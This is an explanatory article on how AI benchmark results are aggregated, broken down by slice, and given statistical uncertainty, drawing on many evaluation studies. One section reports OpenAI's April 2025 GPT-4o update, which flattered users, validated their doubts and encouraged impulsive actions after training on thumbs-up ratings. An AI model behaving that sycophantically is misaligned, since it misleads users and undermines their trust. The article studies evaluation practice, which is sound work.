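# Evaluating AI models at several levels, from overall benchmark scores to specific uses

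## What does an AI evaluation measure, and at what levels can the result be read?

In an AI evaluation, people give an AI model a set of inputs, record what it does, and turn the record into numbers. Developers run evaluations to decide whether a new version of a model beats the old one, customers consult the results when choosing a product, and safety teams look for dangerous behaviour before a release. Most published evaluations of language models (programs that take in text and produce text) use a benchmark, which is a fixed set of questions or tasks with fixed marking rules that different people can run on different models.

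The public mostly sees averages. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took first place on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index with a score of 65, as PYMNTS reported in *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently of their makers, explains in its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* that the index combines nine benchmarks of office work, coding, science and general knowledge. Each model's score summarizes more than 6,000 separate attempts. The scores show which model leads on this particular mix of work. Answering a narrower question, such as whether the model gets drug doses right in Spanish, requires more detailed results, closer to the individual attempts.

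### From one run to a composite index

Terminal-Bench-Science, one of the nine benchmarks, is a convenient example because its results are public at nearly every level. The benchmark is led by researchers at Stanford University and tests agents, which are models that work through a job in many steps using tools, in this case a command-line terminal. In one of its 70 tasks, the agent must use satellite images and a written protocol to classify how each of 40 meltwater lakes on the Greenland ice sheet drained.

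A single test case like this is an *item*. In other benchmarks, an item may be a question, a prompt or a whole conversation. One attempt by the model is a *run*. When the agent finishes, a separate program checks its output, and the run passes only if every check succeeds.

A model can pass an item on one run and fail it on the next, because it chooses its words partly by chance and a small early difference can change the rest of the run. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, treat each run as the toss of a biased coin, where the bias is the probability that a given agent succeeds at a given task. The share of runs that pass is an estimate of this probability, and often a rough one. For example, the Terminal-Bench team gave each model three runs per task, and an agent with a one-in-five chance of solving a task will fail all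 three about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51).

Items that have something in common form a *slice*, a defined subset such as one language, one topic or one type of risk. The 70 tasks fall into five scientific domains, and the leaderboard on Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench-Science* page has a pass rate for each. These are the results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the overall leader there, with the weight of each domain (its share of the 70 tasks):

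| Domain | Tasks | Weight | Pass rate | Weight × rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life sciences | 19 | 0.271 | 59.6% | 16.19 |
| Physical sciences | 17 | 0.243 | 58.8% | 14.29 |
| Mathematical sciences | 17 | 0.243 | 80.4% | 19.52 |
| Engineering sciences | 9 | 0.129 | 70.4% | 9.05 |
| Earth sciences | 8 | 0.114 | 79.2% | 9.05 |
| All | 70 | 1 | 68.1% | 68.10 |

The last column adds up to the benchmark score, and it has to. If every item sits in exactly one slice, then

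overall rate = Σ (weight of slice × rate in slice), with the weights summing to 1.

Most of what follows about averages, slices and real-world rates depends on this identity. Milletarì and Kundu give a smaller example, in which an agent meets only two tasks. It meets one 75% of the time and succeeds on it with probability 0.2; it meets the other 25% of the time and succeeds with probability 0.8. Its overall success rate is 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.35. The success probabilities are properties of the agent, but the task frequencies depend on the world it works in or on whoever assembled the test. If the two frequencies were swapped, the same agent would score 0.65.

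The same calculation applies to any benchmark whose score is a plain average. In *OmniStepBench* (2026), DeepSeek-V4-Pro passed 91.6% of 20 single-step text tasks, 80.9% of 87 multi-step tasks and 54.3% of 55 multi-step tasks that also required tools. Weighted by the number of tasks, the average is 73.2%, which is not especially close to the pass rate for any of the three groups.

The identity holds only if the slices don't overlap. AutomationBench, another benchmark in the index, has agents carry out office workflows across simulated business apps. Each task belongs to one business domain, so the domain scores add up to the total. But a task may involve several apps, so the breakdown by app counts some tasks more than once and the app scores don't add up to the total.

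At the next level up, a composite index combines several benchmarks. Terminal-Bench-Science makes up 15% of the Intelligence Index, so solving the Greenland task on every run adds 1.4 points to a model's benchmark score and 0.2 points to its index score. Solving all eight Earth-science tasks on every run adds 1.7 index points. An *aggregate score* is any score formed by averaging over many items or benchmarks.

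*Refinement* splits a slice into smaller ones, and *coarse-graining* combines slices into larger ones. Milletarì and Kundu take the term "coarse-graining" from physics, where one can describe a fluid molecule by molecule or as a smooth whole. Refinement doesn't change the overall rate, but it shows how the smaller slices contribute to it. Each smaller slice has fewer items, so chance affects its score more.

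Published results seldom make clear which level they describe. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) object to the usual practice of reporting only a model, a benchmark and a score. They propose that every score carry a path through five levels: family, composite, benchmark, split and metric. Their example is the statement "GPT-5 achieves 0.994 on MATH", which refers to accuracy on the advanced-math split of the MATH-500 benchmark, within the Artificial Analysis composite. A split is the same thing as a slice. Their hierarchy stops at the split and its metric, whereas Milletarì and Kundu start from a scenario, such as retail or healthcare, and go down to items and runs, which they call "instances" and "samples".

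### Three choices behind every score

None of these rates exists until somebody has made some decisions. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, break any evaluation into three operations: select the items, score the model on each, and aggregate the item scores. Ordinary accuracy is the simplest case, in which one takes all the items, scores each 0 or 1, and reports the mean. (Hofmann and colleagues use "benchmark refinement" for improving the selection and the aggregation, which has nothing to do with finer slices.)

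A benchmark score depends partly on how the tasks were selected. Scientists proposed 920 tasks for Terminal-Bench-Science, and reviewers accepted 70, partly because they rejected any that the strongest models of the time already solved easily. GPT-6 Astra's score of 68.1% is therefore its pass rate on tasks selected partly for being hard for its predecessors. It doesn't measure the share of scientific work the model can do or predict its performance in an ordinary laboratory. For CritPt, a set of 70 physics problems, Artificial Analysis drops the 30 that seven frontier models solved on all five attempts and counts only the other 40. This is sensible if the aim is to tell strong models apart, but it guarantees a lower score than the full set would give.

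The scoring rule determines what counts as success. Artificial Analysis publishes two figures for GDP.pdf, a test of questions about long professional documents. An answer that meets nine of ten criteria scores 0 under "all-pass" and 0.9 under "mean pass". In AutomationBench, the agent earns credit for each objective it completes, but it scores zero on the whole task if it violates a guardrail (something it must leave intact).

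A plain mean is the default way to aggregate results. Hofmann and colleagues instead estimate ability using item response theory, a method from educational testing in which a correct answer to a hard question shifts the estimate differently from a correct answer to an easy one. The weighted-average identity does not apply to such a score.

A revision of the index in October 2026 shows how much these choices matter. Artificial Analysis replaced most of the public questions with private ones and gave more weight to agent tasks. *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that the top model's lead over the strongest open-weight model (one whose files anyone can download) grew from 3 points to 12, although the models themselves had not got worse. Artificial Analysis (2026) had already overhauled the index in June, when it upgraded three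 of the benchmarks, dropped another and reweighted the rest.

### What a model can do, tends to do, and does in use

A pass rate describes a single attempt. Milletarì and Kundu also consider two quantities that describe k attempts at an item with success probability ρ. *Pass@k* is the chance that at least one attempt succeeds, 1 − (1 − ρ)^k, and *pass^k* is the chance that all k succeed, ρ^k. Pass@k approximates what an agent can do given a few tries, while pass^k is closer to what a user can rely on.

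In the two-task example, where the overall rate is 35%, the agent solves a task at least once in five attempts about 75% of the time and in all five about 8% of the time. One has to calculate these figures for each task and then average them. Putting the overall rate of 0.35 into the formulas gives 88% and 0.5%, which are both wrong because the overall rate doesn't show that one task was easy and the other hard.

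Milletarì and Kundu compared the model Qwen-3.8-27b before and after reinforcement fine-tuning (further training that rewards successful attempts) on five business scenarios of about 100 tasks each. The single-attempt pass rate rose in all five, by about 4 points in retail and 14.5 in banking support. When each version had five attempts, the difference between them was no longer statistically significant, and with twenty it had almost disappeared. Training most likely made the model succeed more often at tasks it could already do sometimes.

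The distinction between capability and tendency also applies to unwanted behaviour. Whether a model *can* write working malware is a question of capability, which evaluators test by trying hard to get the model to succeed. Whether it deletes a user's files unasked is a question of tendency, since any agent with access to the files can delete them. The relevant measure of tendency is the *elicitation probability*, the chance that one run on a given prompt shows a given behaviour.

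How often the failure happens in practice also depends on what people send. The *deployment distribution* is the mix of inputs a model meets in real use, including how often each kind occurs. *Prevalence* is how often a behaviour occurs in that distribution, for example per 100,000 messages, and the identity gives it when the weights are replaced by deployment shares. Suppose one message in a thousand is a question about a drug dose in Spanish, and the model gives a dangerous answer to 2% of them. If it never does so elsewhere, the prevalence is 2 per 100,000 messages. A test made up only of such questions would show a failure rate of 2%, which is a thousand times higher but also correct.

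*Distribution shift* is a difference between the inputs in a test and the inputs in use, or between use last year and use now. Sometimes only the mix of slices changes, as when 0.75 and 0.25 swapped places above, and evaluators can keep the slice rates and update the weights. Sometimes the inputs inside a slice change, for example when users start pasting in scanned prescriptions, and the old slice rate no longer holds. More runs on the same items don't help in either case; Milletarì and Kundu point out that they cannot correct an unrepresentative mix.

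Evaluators can bring a test somewhat closer to the deployment distribution by looking only at the slices they will use. *Evaluating AI Meeting Summaries with a Reusable Cross-Domain Pipeline* (2026) tested three models on the records of 114 meetings, then reran all three on only the two slices that mattered for the product, private meetings and city councils, excluding the White House material. GPT-5.4 came first for completeness on both slices, but GPT-5-mini had the best coverage on the council meetings, so the choice of model still depended on whether the buyer cared more about completeness or coverage.

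*Severity* is how much harm one occurrence of a failure does, and it is separate from prevalence. A clumsy sentence in one reply out of fifty may matter less than a lethal dose recommended in one reply out of a million. Pass rates don't reflect severity unless someone builds it into the scoring, and the usual ways of doing this are crude. AutomationBench gives zero to an agent that breaks a guardrail, for example by wrecking a customer's records, and also to an agent that achieves nothing.

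### How reporting by subgroup began

The idea of breaking results down by group came to AI from other fields. In 1998 the US Food and Drug Administration required clinical trials to report results by age, race and gender, after women overdosed on drugs that companies had tested only on men. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) cites that precedent. It also cites crash tests, which began using dummies with female proportions only after researchers found that women suffered more serious head injuries in side impacts.

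The founding case in machine learning is *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), which examined three commercial systems that classified faces as male or female. Lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% and 86.2% of two standard test sets of the time, so by the identity above, errors on darker faces could have little effect on the average. *Gender Shades* used a new test set balanced by skin type and gender. Each system misclassified at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men, but the error rates for darker-skinned women were 20.8%, 34.5% and 34.7%. MIT News reported that for women with the darkest of the six skin types on the dermatologists' scale, two of the systems were wrong 46.5% and 46.8% of the time, close to the 50% expected from random guessing.

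Mitchell and colleagues proposed that every model come with a model card, a document of a page or two that lists the model's intended uses, the uses it does not suit, and its results by group and by combinations of groups. To show why combinations matter, they cite a lawsuit that Emma DeGraffenreid and others lost against General Motors in 1976. The judges reasoned that the company could not be discriminating against Black women because it hired many women and many Black people. But the women it hired were white secretaries and the Black people were men in the factories, so counting women and Black people separately hid the absence of Black women.

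In *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022) tested 30 language models, now long out of use, on 42 scenarios. They defined a scenario as a combination of task, domain and language, so each one is a slice. They listed the scenarios they wanted to cover before choosing which to run, which made the gaps easy to see. Developers had previously tested their models on an average of 17.9% of the 16 core scenarios, and the project raised that to 96%. They also found performance gaps between groups wherever they had demographic data. For example, OPT, the most accurate model on a collection of tweets, needed 1.506 bits to encode each byte of White English and 2.114 for African American English (lower is better).

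The habit has spread less than its inventors hoped. *Position* (2026), a position paper on fairness that compares documentation formats, classes subgroup results in model cards as only recommended and proposes a "Fairness Card" that would require them. Reuel and colleagues gathered public results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks and found that 96.5% of the reported scores lacked at least one basic setting needed to reproduce them. For 98.2% of the model-benchmark pairs, only one party had published a result.

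## What does a single average score hide, and when is it enough?

Suppose a hospital is choosing between two models on the strength of a 1,000-question test. In the test, 900 questions are routine and 100 are about drug doses. These are the results:

| Slice | Weight | A's pass rate | B's pass rate | A's errors | B's errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 0.9 | 95% | 92% | 45 | 72 |
| Drug doses | 0.1 | 50% | 75% | 50 | 25 |
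| All | 1 | 90.5% | 90.3% | 95 | 97 |

Model A leads by two questions in a thousand, although it gets twice as many doses wrong. The average counts every error the same, so A's 27 fewer routine errors outweigh its 25 extra dose errors. To a hospital, the extra dose errors would probably matter more.

A's lead also depends on the share of dose questions in the test. If that share is w, the lead in percentage points is 3(1 − w) − 25w = 3 − 28w, which is positive only when w is below 10.7%. If the test had contained 108 dose questions instead of 100, B would have come first.

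You can infer very little about A's performance on doses from its overall score alone. If a model's overall pass rate is s, its pass rate on a slice that makes up a fraction w of the test can be as low as (s − (1 − w))/w, which happens when it gets everything outside the slice right. For A, the lowest possible pass rate on doses is (0.905 − 0.9)/0.1, or 5%, and the highest is 100%. If a slice makes up less than 9.5% of the test, a model could fail everything in it and still score 90.5% overall.

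### When the weak spot is one slice

The Cisco benchmark in *Evaluating AI Meeting Summaries with a Reusable Cross-Domain Pipeline* has a weak slice of this kind. Judge models measured the share of claims in each summary that agreed with a reference summary. Over all 114 meetings, the three models in the main test had accuracies between 0.553 and 0.583. They scored between 0.688 and 0.724 on council meetings and private meetings, but only between 0.420 and 0.465 on White House press briefings. A manager who saw only the overall scores would have concluded that the models were mediocre everywhere.

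The test was partly at fault. In one briefing, the judges found on average that about 31 of a summary's 48 claims had no support in the reference, but that none contradicted it. The reference was probably too coarse, and the summary may have contained more detail. Cisco's later rerun left the briefings out for this reason. In that rerun, GPT-5-mini beat GPT-5.4, the overall leader, on coverage of the council meetings. This is weak evidence of a real reversal, because the gap was 1.2 points (85.8% to 84.6%) over 34 meetings, one of which had an empty reference.

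Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MADE*, looked for such reversals on a larger scale. They built a team of AI agents that searches evaluation records for patterns, and language experts used it on 8.66 million records in 26 languages. Qwen3-8B beat Llama-3.1-8B by 79.6% to 68.2% on a multilingual set of mathematics problems, but Llama won by 55.2% to 42.4% on the Swahili problems. The overall winner among four small models was not the best choice in 12.0% of 301 combinations of language and task. Some of these reversals are probably due to chance. Qwen3-8B scored 71.43% and another model 89.80% on a set of German reading questions about travel and daily life, but these percentages are consistent with a set of only 49 questions.

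A breakdown by language can miss a language problem. In *Failure-Centered Runtime Evaluation for Deployed Trilingual Public-Space Agents*, Meng (2026) found this with a digital receptionist in the lobby of an international financial institution. Meng asked it 27 questions, each in Mandarin, Cantonese and English, covering nine kinds of topic at three levels of provocation. An automatic judge gave each answer up to 3 points on each of eight criteria, for a maximum of 24. The overall average was 23.15, with 23.19 for Mandarin, 22.89 for Cantonese and 23.37 for English, so no language stood out as weak.

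Meng then compared the three answers to each question. The scores differed in 14 of the 27 groups, and in five of them the best and worst languages were at least 3 points apart. On one provocative question, the English answer scored 24, the Mandarin 23 and the Cantonese 15. On another, English scored lowest at 19, while Cantonese scored 24. The lowest-scoring language varied by question, so the language averages stayed close.

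This was a small pilot, with one answer per question in each language and no human review of the scores. The average gap across all 27 groups was 1.33 points, which implies that nine of the 14 groups differed by exactly one point. A one-point gap could easily be noise in the judge's scoring, but the gaps in the other five groups are harder to dismiss. The judge also rated the three lowest-scoring answers "excellent" on its separate risk scale. It gave all 81 answers full marks for consistency across languages because it saw each answer without the versions in the other two languages.

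### Equal scores, different failures

Two models can fail equally often and still be very different to use. Liu and colleagues compared Qwen3-235B and Llama-3.1-405B on prompts about conflicts between Chinese and other cultures. The models were statistically tied at 94.28% and 95.29%, but their typical errors differed. When a prompt stated that Spanish cultures do not treat mountains as spiritual, Qwen3 responded that people in the Andes revere them, and lost the mark for not answering in the required either-or format. Llama was more likely to accept a false premise, such as that Chinese friendships are primarily utilitarian, and elaborate on it.

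A company that serves customers in several countries would much rather have a model refuse the format than go along with a stereotype. The evidence that the two models differ in this way is slim, though. Refusing the format made up 35.29% of Qwen3's errors, and going along with a stereotype made up 78.57% of Llama's. These percentages are consistent with 17 errors by Qwen3 and 14 by Llama on a test of 297 prompts. If those counts are right, the contrast is based on only 6 answers from Qwen3 and 11 from Llama.

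An update can also change many of a model's answers while barely moving its average score. On 551 Dutch questions that draw on regional knowledge, Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.36 points higher than its predecessor, Llama-3-8B. It corrected 67 of the older model's errors but made 65 new ones, a net gain of two questions. On a Portuguese version of the same benchmark, the overall score fell by 1.63 points, but it rose by 12.5 points in the humanities and fell by 22.7 in macroeconomics.

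Even a score of zero on a single item can have several causes. Yang and Hou (2026), in *Accuracy Hides How Language Models Fail*, gave five models mathematics problems and limited each answer to 2,048 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). Three Qwen models hit this limit before giving a final answer in 49 of 450 attempts, and two DeepSeek models did so in 5 of 300. Those attempts score zero, as finished but wrong answers do, but the remedy is different. When Yang and Hou raised the limit to 8,192 tokens for the DeepSeek models, all their answers fitted.

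The marking procedure made an even bigger difference. Under fixed rules for matching answers, DeepSeek trailed Qwen by 7.89 points. When Yang and Hou had three judge models re-check answers that the rules might have rejected by mistake, DeepSeek came out 6.89 points ahead. The re-check covered 70 of DeepSeek's 75 rejected answers but only 24 of Qwen's 77, so it doesn't settle which family is better. Still, the choice of marking procedure moved the comparison by almost 15 points, and readers of an accuracy figure rarely see that choice.

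### Right answers for the wrong reasons

A model can also score well in ways that would not work outside the test. Gu, Fu and colleagues at Microsoft Research (2025), in *The Illusion of Readiness*, tested six models of that time for this on medical questions that pair a short case description with an image, such as an X-ray. They took multiple-choice questions from two sets, named after the medical journals NEJM and JAMA, and asked each one with and without its image. They also picked out 175 NEJM questions that clinicians agreed could not be answered without the image. Random guessing on these would score 20%.

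| Model | NEJM with image | NEJM without | JAMA with image | JAMA without | 175 image-dependent questions, without image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80.9% | 67.6% | 86.6% | 82.9% | 37.7% |
| OpenAI o3 | 80.9% | 67.0% | 84.8% | 82.7% | 37.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.0% | 65.0% | 84.8% | 74.9% | 37.1% |
| GPT-4o | 66.9% | 37.3% | 69.9% | 68.9% | 3.4% |

GPT-5 lost less than four points on JAMA without the images, so its JAMA score mostly measures how well it reads case descriptions. Without images, GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored almost twice the guessing rate on the 175 questions. They may have memorized some of the questions, many of which are online, or learned which diagnoses tend to be correct.

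Gu and colleagues tested the second explanation by replacing wrong options with irrelevant ones from other questions, which should lower accuracy if models rely on familiar sets of options. Without images, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 37.7% to 29.2% with two replacements and to 20.0%, the guessing rate, with four. With images, it rose from 66.3% to 90.9%, as one would expect if the replacements made the wrong options easier to rule out.

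In another test, Gu and colleagues replaced the image in each of 40 questions with one that made a wrong option correct. GPT-5's accuracy dropped from 83.3% to 51.7%. They concede that the new images may have been harder to read, so the drop can't be attributed entirely to the model matching familiar images with familiar answers.

GPT-4o scored 3.4%, the lowest in the table, but this may reflect the safest behaviour. It often refused to answer when the image was missing, and a refusal scores zero on accuracy, just as a wrong diagnosis does.

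The benchmarks also differ in the skills they require. Gu and colleagues had clinicians rate them on ten criteria, such as how many steps of reasoning a question needs and whether the text alone is enough to answer it. The clinicians rated NEJM high on both reasoning and image reading. JAMA needed a lot of reasoning but little use of the images, and a third set, OmniMedVQA, was low on both. A mean over the three would combine different skills, so it would be of little use to a hospital that wanted help with X-rays.

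### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In the cases above, an analyst with the full results could find the failure by breaking them down or by changing the questions. Breaking down the existing results would probably not have revealed the problem with OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, the main model in ChatGPT, because no test tracked the behaviour that went wrong.

After the update, the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's post-mortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes how this got through its review. In reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for highly rated answers, OpenAI had added a reward based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update also included changes involving memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial separately,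 but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before the release, OpenAI ran offline evaluations, which are fixed test sets for abilities such as mathematics, coding and chat. The results "generally looked good", including those for behaviour. OpenAI also ran A/B tests, giving a small share of users the new version and comparing the results with those of the old one. These tests suggested that users liked the update. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users and high-stakes topics such as suicide. OpenAI had research projects on related problems, such as emotional reliance, but its release process had no test for sycophancy.

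The only warning came from some of the expert testers who talk to each new model before release. They said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but didn't identify sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI released the update anyway because the test users had responded well, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. According to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the problem, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

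The A/B test was a poor safeguard because it shared a bias with the training. OpenAI had trained the model partly on thumbs-up ratings, then included thumbs-up ratings in the test's measures of success. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, so a more sycophantic model could do well in both training and the test. OpenAI's account contains no scores, so outsiders can't check how good the results were. OpenAI has promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when the A/B tests look good.

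### When an average is enough

Choosing a model by its overall score still usually works well. In Liu and colleagues' comparison of 301 slices, the overall winner was also the best choice for 88% of them. In Cisco's main test, GPT-5.1 led on completeness and coverage in all three kinds of meeting, and its summary was the most complete for 100 of the 113 meetings that all three models summarized.

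An average works in cases like GPT-5.1's because a model with a higher pass rate than another in every slice also has the higher average, whatever the weights, as long as both models face the same mix. The weights can affect which model has the higher average only when the models' order differs between slices, as it did for doses and routine questions. An average is therefore enough to choose between two models when their order is the same in every slice the buyer cares about.

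Researchers have a reason to expect such agreement even without checking every slice, because scores on different benchmarks tend to rise and fall together. Factor analysis is a statistical method that looks for a few hidden quantities that could account for such a pattern. With a single factor, the score of model m on benchmark b is approximately

c_b + λ_b × g_m,

where c_b reflects how easy the benchmark is, g_m is the model's general ability, and λ_b measures how strongly the benchmark depends on it. If λ_b is positive for every benchmark, a model with a higher g should do better on all of them, and any average will rank the models in much the same order.

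*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026) reviews several studies of this kind. Ilić and colleagues found a single general factor. Burnell and colleagues found three factors that explain a large part of the variation between models, and interpreted them as reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. Ruan and colleagues linked such hidden abilities to the amount of computation used in training, which let them predict how new models from a known family would score.

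Zhou and colleagues point out that these factors depend on which models and benchmarks the analyst includes. The factors also describe whole benchmarks, whereas a user cares about how the model will do on the next question. In the preprint of their paper (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025), they give the example of DeepSeek-R1, which scored 79.8% on AIME, a mathematics competition. Someone who knew only that score would have to assign the easiest and hardest problems in the set the same chance of success.

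Their alternative is a set of 18 general scales, which cover abilities such as logical reasoning, areas of knowledge, and other features that make a question harder, such as length. Each scale has a rubric that grades how much a question demands, from 0 to 5 or more. A puzzle about a character's false belief may rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. A language model applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 63 tasks, and the researchers ran 15 models on the questions. A model's ability on a scale is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time.

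In a simplified example with four scales, a model with abilities (1, 2, 4, 2) should fail a question with demands (0, 4, 1, 0), because the question demands 4 on the second scale and the model has only 2. For actual predictions, Zhou and colleagues train a small statistical model on the demand levels and the AI model's past results. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary that followed publication in *Nature*, reports that such predictions are about 88% accurate on new tasks for models such as GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B. Judging this figure also requires the models' pass rates, because if a model passes 80% of the questions, a forecaster who always predicts success will be right 80% of the time.

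The scales also help explain why average scores on similar-sounding benchmarks differ. Microsoft reports that the same model can score above 90% on one test of "reasoning" and below 15% on another, because the second is far more demanding.

A general factor is little help in several situations, one of which is when all models share a failure. Factor analysis explains differences between models, and there is no difference to explain if every model does similarly badly on a slice. On exam questions in Yoruba, for example, every leading model that Liu and colleagues examined scored between 43% and 45%. They estimate that shared failures like this account for about 35% of the weak slices they studied in less common languages.

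A single average is also less useful when two models have nearly the same general ability, because they differ mostly in ways the general factor leaves out. Models A and B are an extreme case. The buyers who most need help are often choosing between leading models with similar scores, where the general factor helps least.

The general scales measure a model's abilities rather than its tendencies, and Zhou and colleagues leave extending them to safety for future work. The sycophantic GPT-4o would probably have had much the same ability profile as the version it replaced. Even for abilities, a method that is right 88% of the time could miss every instance of a failure that occurs once in 10,000 questions, and its accuracy would hardly change.

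### Publishing results item by item

Most of the analyses above needed the model's individual answers. Nobody could have found the 65 new errors behind Llama's 0.36-point gain from the two scores alone, and Meng had to match up the three answers to each question. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) proposes that evaluators publish, by default, the question, the exact input and settings, the model's response and its score for every item. The hospital could then weight the dose questions as it liked and recalculate the averages. Evaluators already produce all this information but usually discard it once they have the score.

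The proposal is demonstrated with OpenEval, an archive in a common format of more than 10.7 million responses by 444 models to over 160,000 items. One analysis of the archive examined a bAbI benchmark task meant to test simple deduction. A typical question states that wolves are afraid of mice and that Emily is a wolf, and asks what Emily is afraid of. When the researchers grouped the items by which models tended to get them right, the groups matched the answers almost perfectly. All 240 items with the answer "sheep" fell into one group, and 326 of the 332 with the answer "wolf" fell into another. Some models may simply have favoured certain animals, for instance because wolves are natural to fear. The average score on the task would then partly reflect this preference.

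Results on individual questions also help to find bad ones. On a sound question, strong models should do better than weak ones. On two questions from MMLU, a widely used knowledge test, some models with high scores on the rest of the test did worse than models with low scores. Such a question may be ambiguous, or its answer key may be wrong.

The main objection is contamination, meaning that public questions may end up in the training data of new models and make their scores too high. The proposal's reply is that developers can filter out known questions more easily than unknown ones, and that outsiders can investigate suspicious scores only if they have the data. It also allows evaluators to hold some items back, restrict access to verified researchers, or publish after a delay. The other objection is the extra work of converting the files, checking them and maintaining the archive, although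 evaluators wouldn't have to run the models again.

Artificial Analysis did the opposite when it made most of its index questions private. The two aims are partly compatible, because an evaluator could keep the questions private and still publish a score and a slice label for each one. The hospital could then work out its own average if the labels marked the dose questions, but it would have to trust that the questions were sound.

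## How far can a score on a small slice be trusted?

In the hospital's test, models A and B answered only 100 questions about drug doses, and a different 100 questions would have given somewhat different scores. Statisticians express this uncertainty as a 95% interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in 95% of repeated tests. The interval around B's 25-point lead on doses is about ±13 points, so B is almost certainly better at them. The interval around A's overall lead of 0.2 points is about ±2.6 points, so that lead could easily be due to chance. The smaller slice gives the firmer conclusion because the gap on it is much larger. Most gaps are smaller than 25 points, though, and many slices have far fewer than 100 items.

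### Two sources of chance

A slice's pass rate depends partly on chance, both in which items evaluators choose and in whether the model passes an item on a given run. Milletarì and Kundu show how these two sources of chance combine when a slice has M items and the model attempts each one N times.

1. On one item, the model has some chance ρ of passing. Its observed pass rate over N runs varies around ρ with variance ρ(1 − ρ)/N. (Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, and its square root is the standard deviation.)
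2. Some items are harder than others, so ρ differs between items. Its variance across items is τ².
3. The observed pass rate on a randomly chosen item varies for both reasons, and the two variances add up to τ² + the average of ρ(1 − ρ)/N.
4. Averaging over M independently chosen items divides this sum by M.

The result is

variance of the slice's pass rate = (variance between items + average variance within items) / number of items.

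Running the model more times on each item reduces only the part of the score's variance that comes from within items. It gives a better estimate of the model's chances on the items in the test, but no information about the items evaluators could have chosen instead. Adding items also reduces the part that comes from differences between items.

Suppose a model has an average pass rate of 0.8, with a standard deviation of 0.3 between items. The variance between items is 0.3² = 0.09. The average of ρ² is 0.8² + 0.3² = 0.73, so the average of ρ(1 − ρ) is 0.8 − 0.73 = 0.07. With one run per item, the variance of a single item's score is 0.09 + 0.07 = 0.16. Dividing this by the number of items, taking the square root and multiplying by 1.96 gives the half-width of the 95% interval.

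| Items | Runs per item | Total attempts | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | ±2.5 points |
| 50 | 1 | 50 | ±11.1 points |
| 50 | 10 | 500 | ±8.6 points |
| 50 | no limit | no limit | ±8.3 points |
| 83 | 1 | 83 | ±8.6 points |
| 500 | 1 | 500 | ±3.5 points |

Running each of 50 items ten times takes 500 attempts but gives no more precision than running 83 items once each. Using the 500 attempts on 500 different items would narrow the interval to ±3.5 points.

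A standard deviation of 0.3 between items is realistic for agents. The standard errors that Milletarì and Kundu report for their five business scenarios imply standard deviations of roughly 0.3 to 0.4 across tasks. Some benchmarks are even more extreme. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) used *HiBayES*, a statistical framework from the UK AI Security Institute, to analyse four models on GAIA, a benchmark of 165 tasks for agents, with ten runs per task. On most tasks, the model either passed every time or failed every time, so repeating those tasks adds almost nothing to the precision of the average.

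A common mistake is to count every run as a separate item. Milletarì and Kundu simulated a test of 20 tasks with 20 runs each. Treating the 400 results as independent gave a standard error of 2.5 points, but the correct figure was 7.3. As they increased the runs to 100 per task, the incorrect standard error kept shrinking while the correct one levelled off.

*scBench* (2026), which tests agents on analyzing gene activity in single cells, avoids this mistake. Its evaluators run each of the 394 items three times, average the three results, and calculate the interval from the spread of the 394 averages. That spread already includes both kinds of variance, so they don't have to estimate them separately. They repeat the procedure for each slice, using only the items in it.

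### A fixed benchmark or all similar items

The ±8.6 points above is the uncertainty in the model's score on all items like the 50 in the test. For its score on those 50 alone, the variance between items doesn't add uncertainty, because the items are fixed. The interval with ten runs per item is then ±2.3 points, and it shrinks towards zero as the number of runs increases.

Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) name the two quantities in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). *Benchmark accuracy* is performance on the fixed set of questions, and *generalized accuracy* is performance on all potential questions similar to those in the set. A developer checking whether an update broke anything in a standard test needs benchmark accuracy, while the hospital needs generalized accuracy because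 its staff will not be asking the test questions.

Keller and colleagues compared ways of calculating intervals for benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy, using a simulation and results from 22 frontier models on three benchmarks. The usual method divides the standard deviation of the question scores by the square root of the number of questions. According to NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, this gives valid intervals for generalized accuracy but needlessly wide ones for benchmark accuracy. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. In these pairs, one model is better at the benchmark's questions, but there are too few of them to establish that it is better at questions of this kind.

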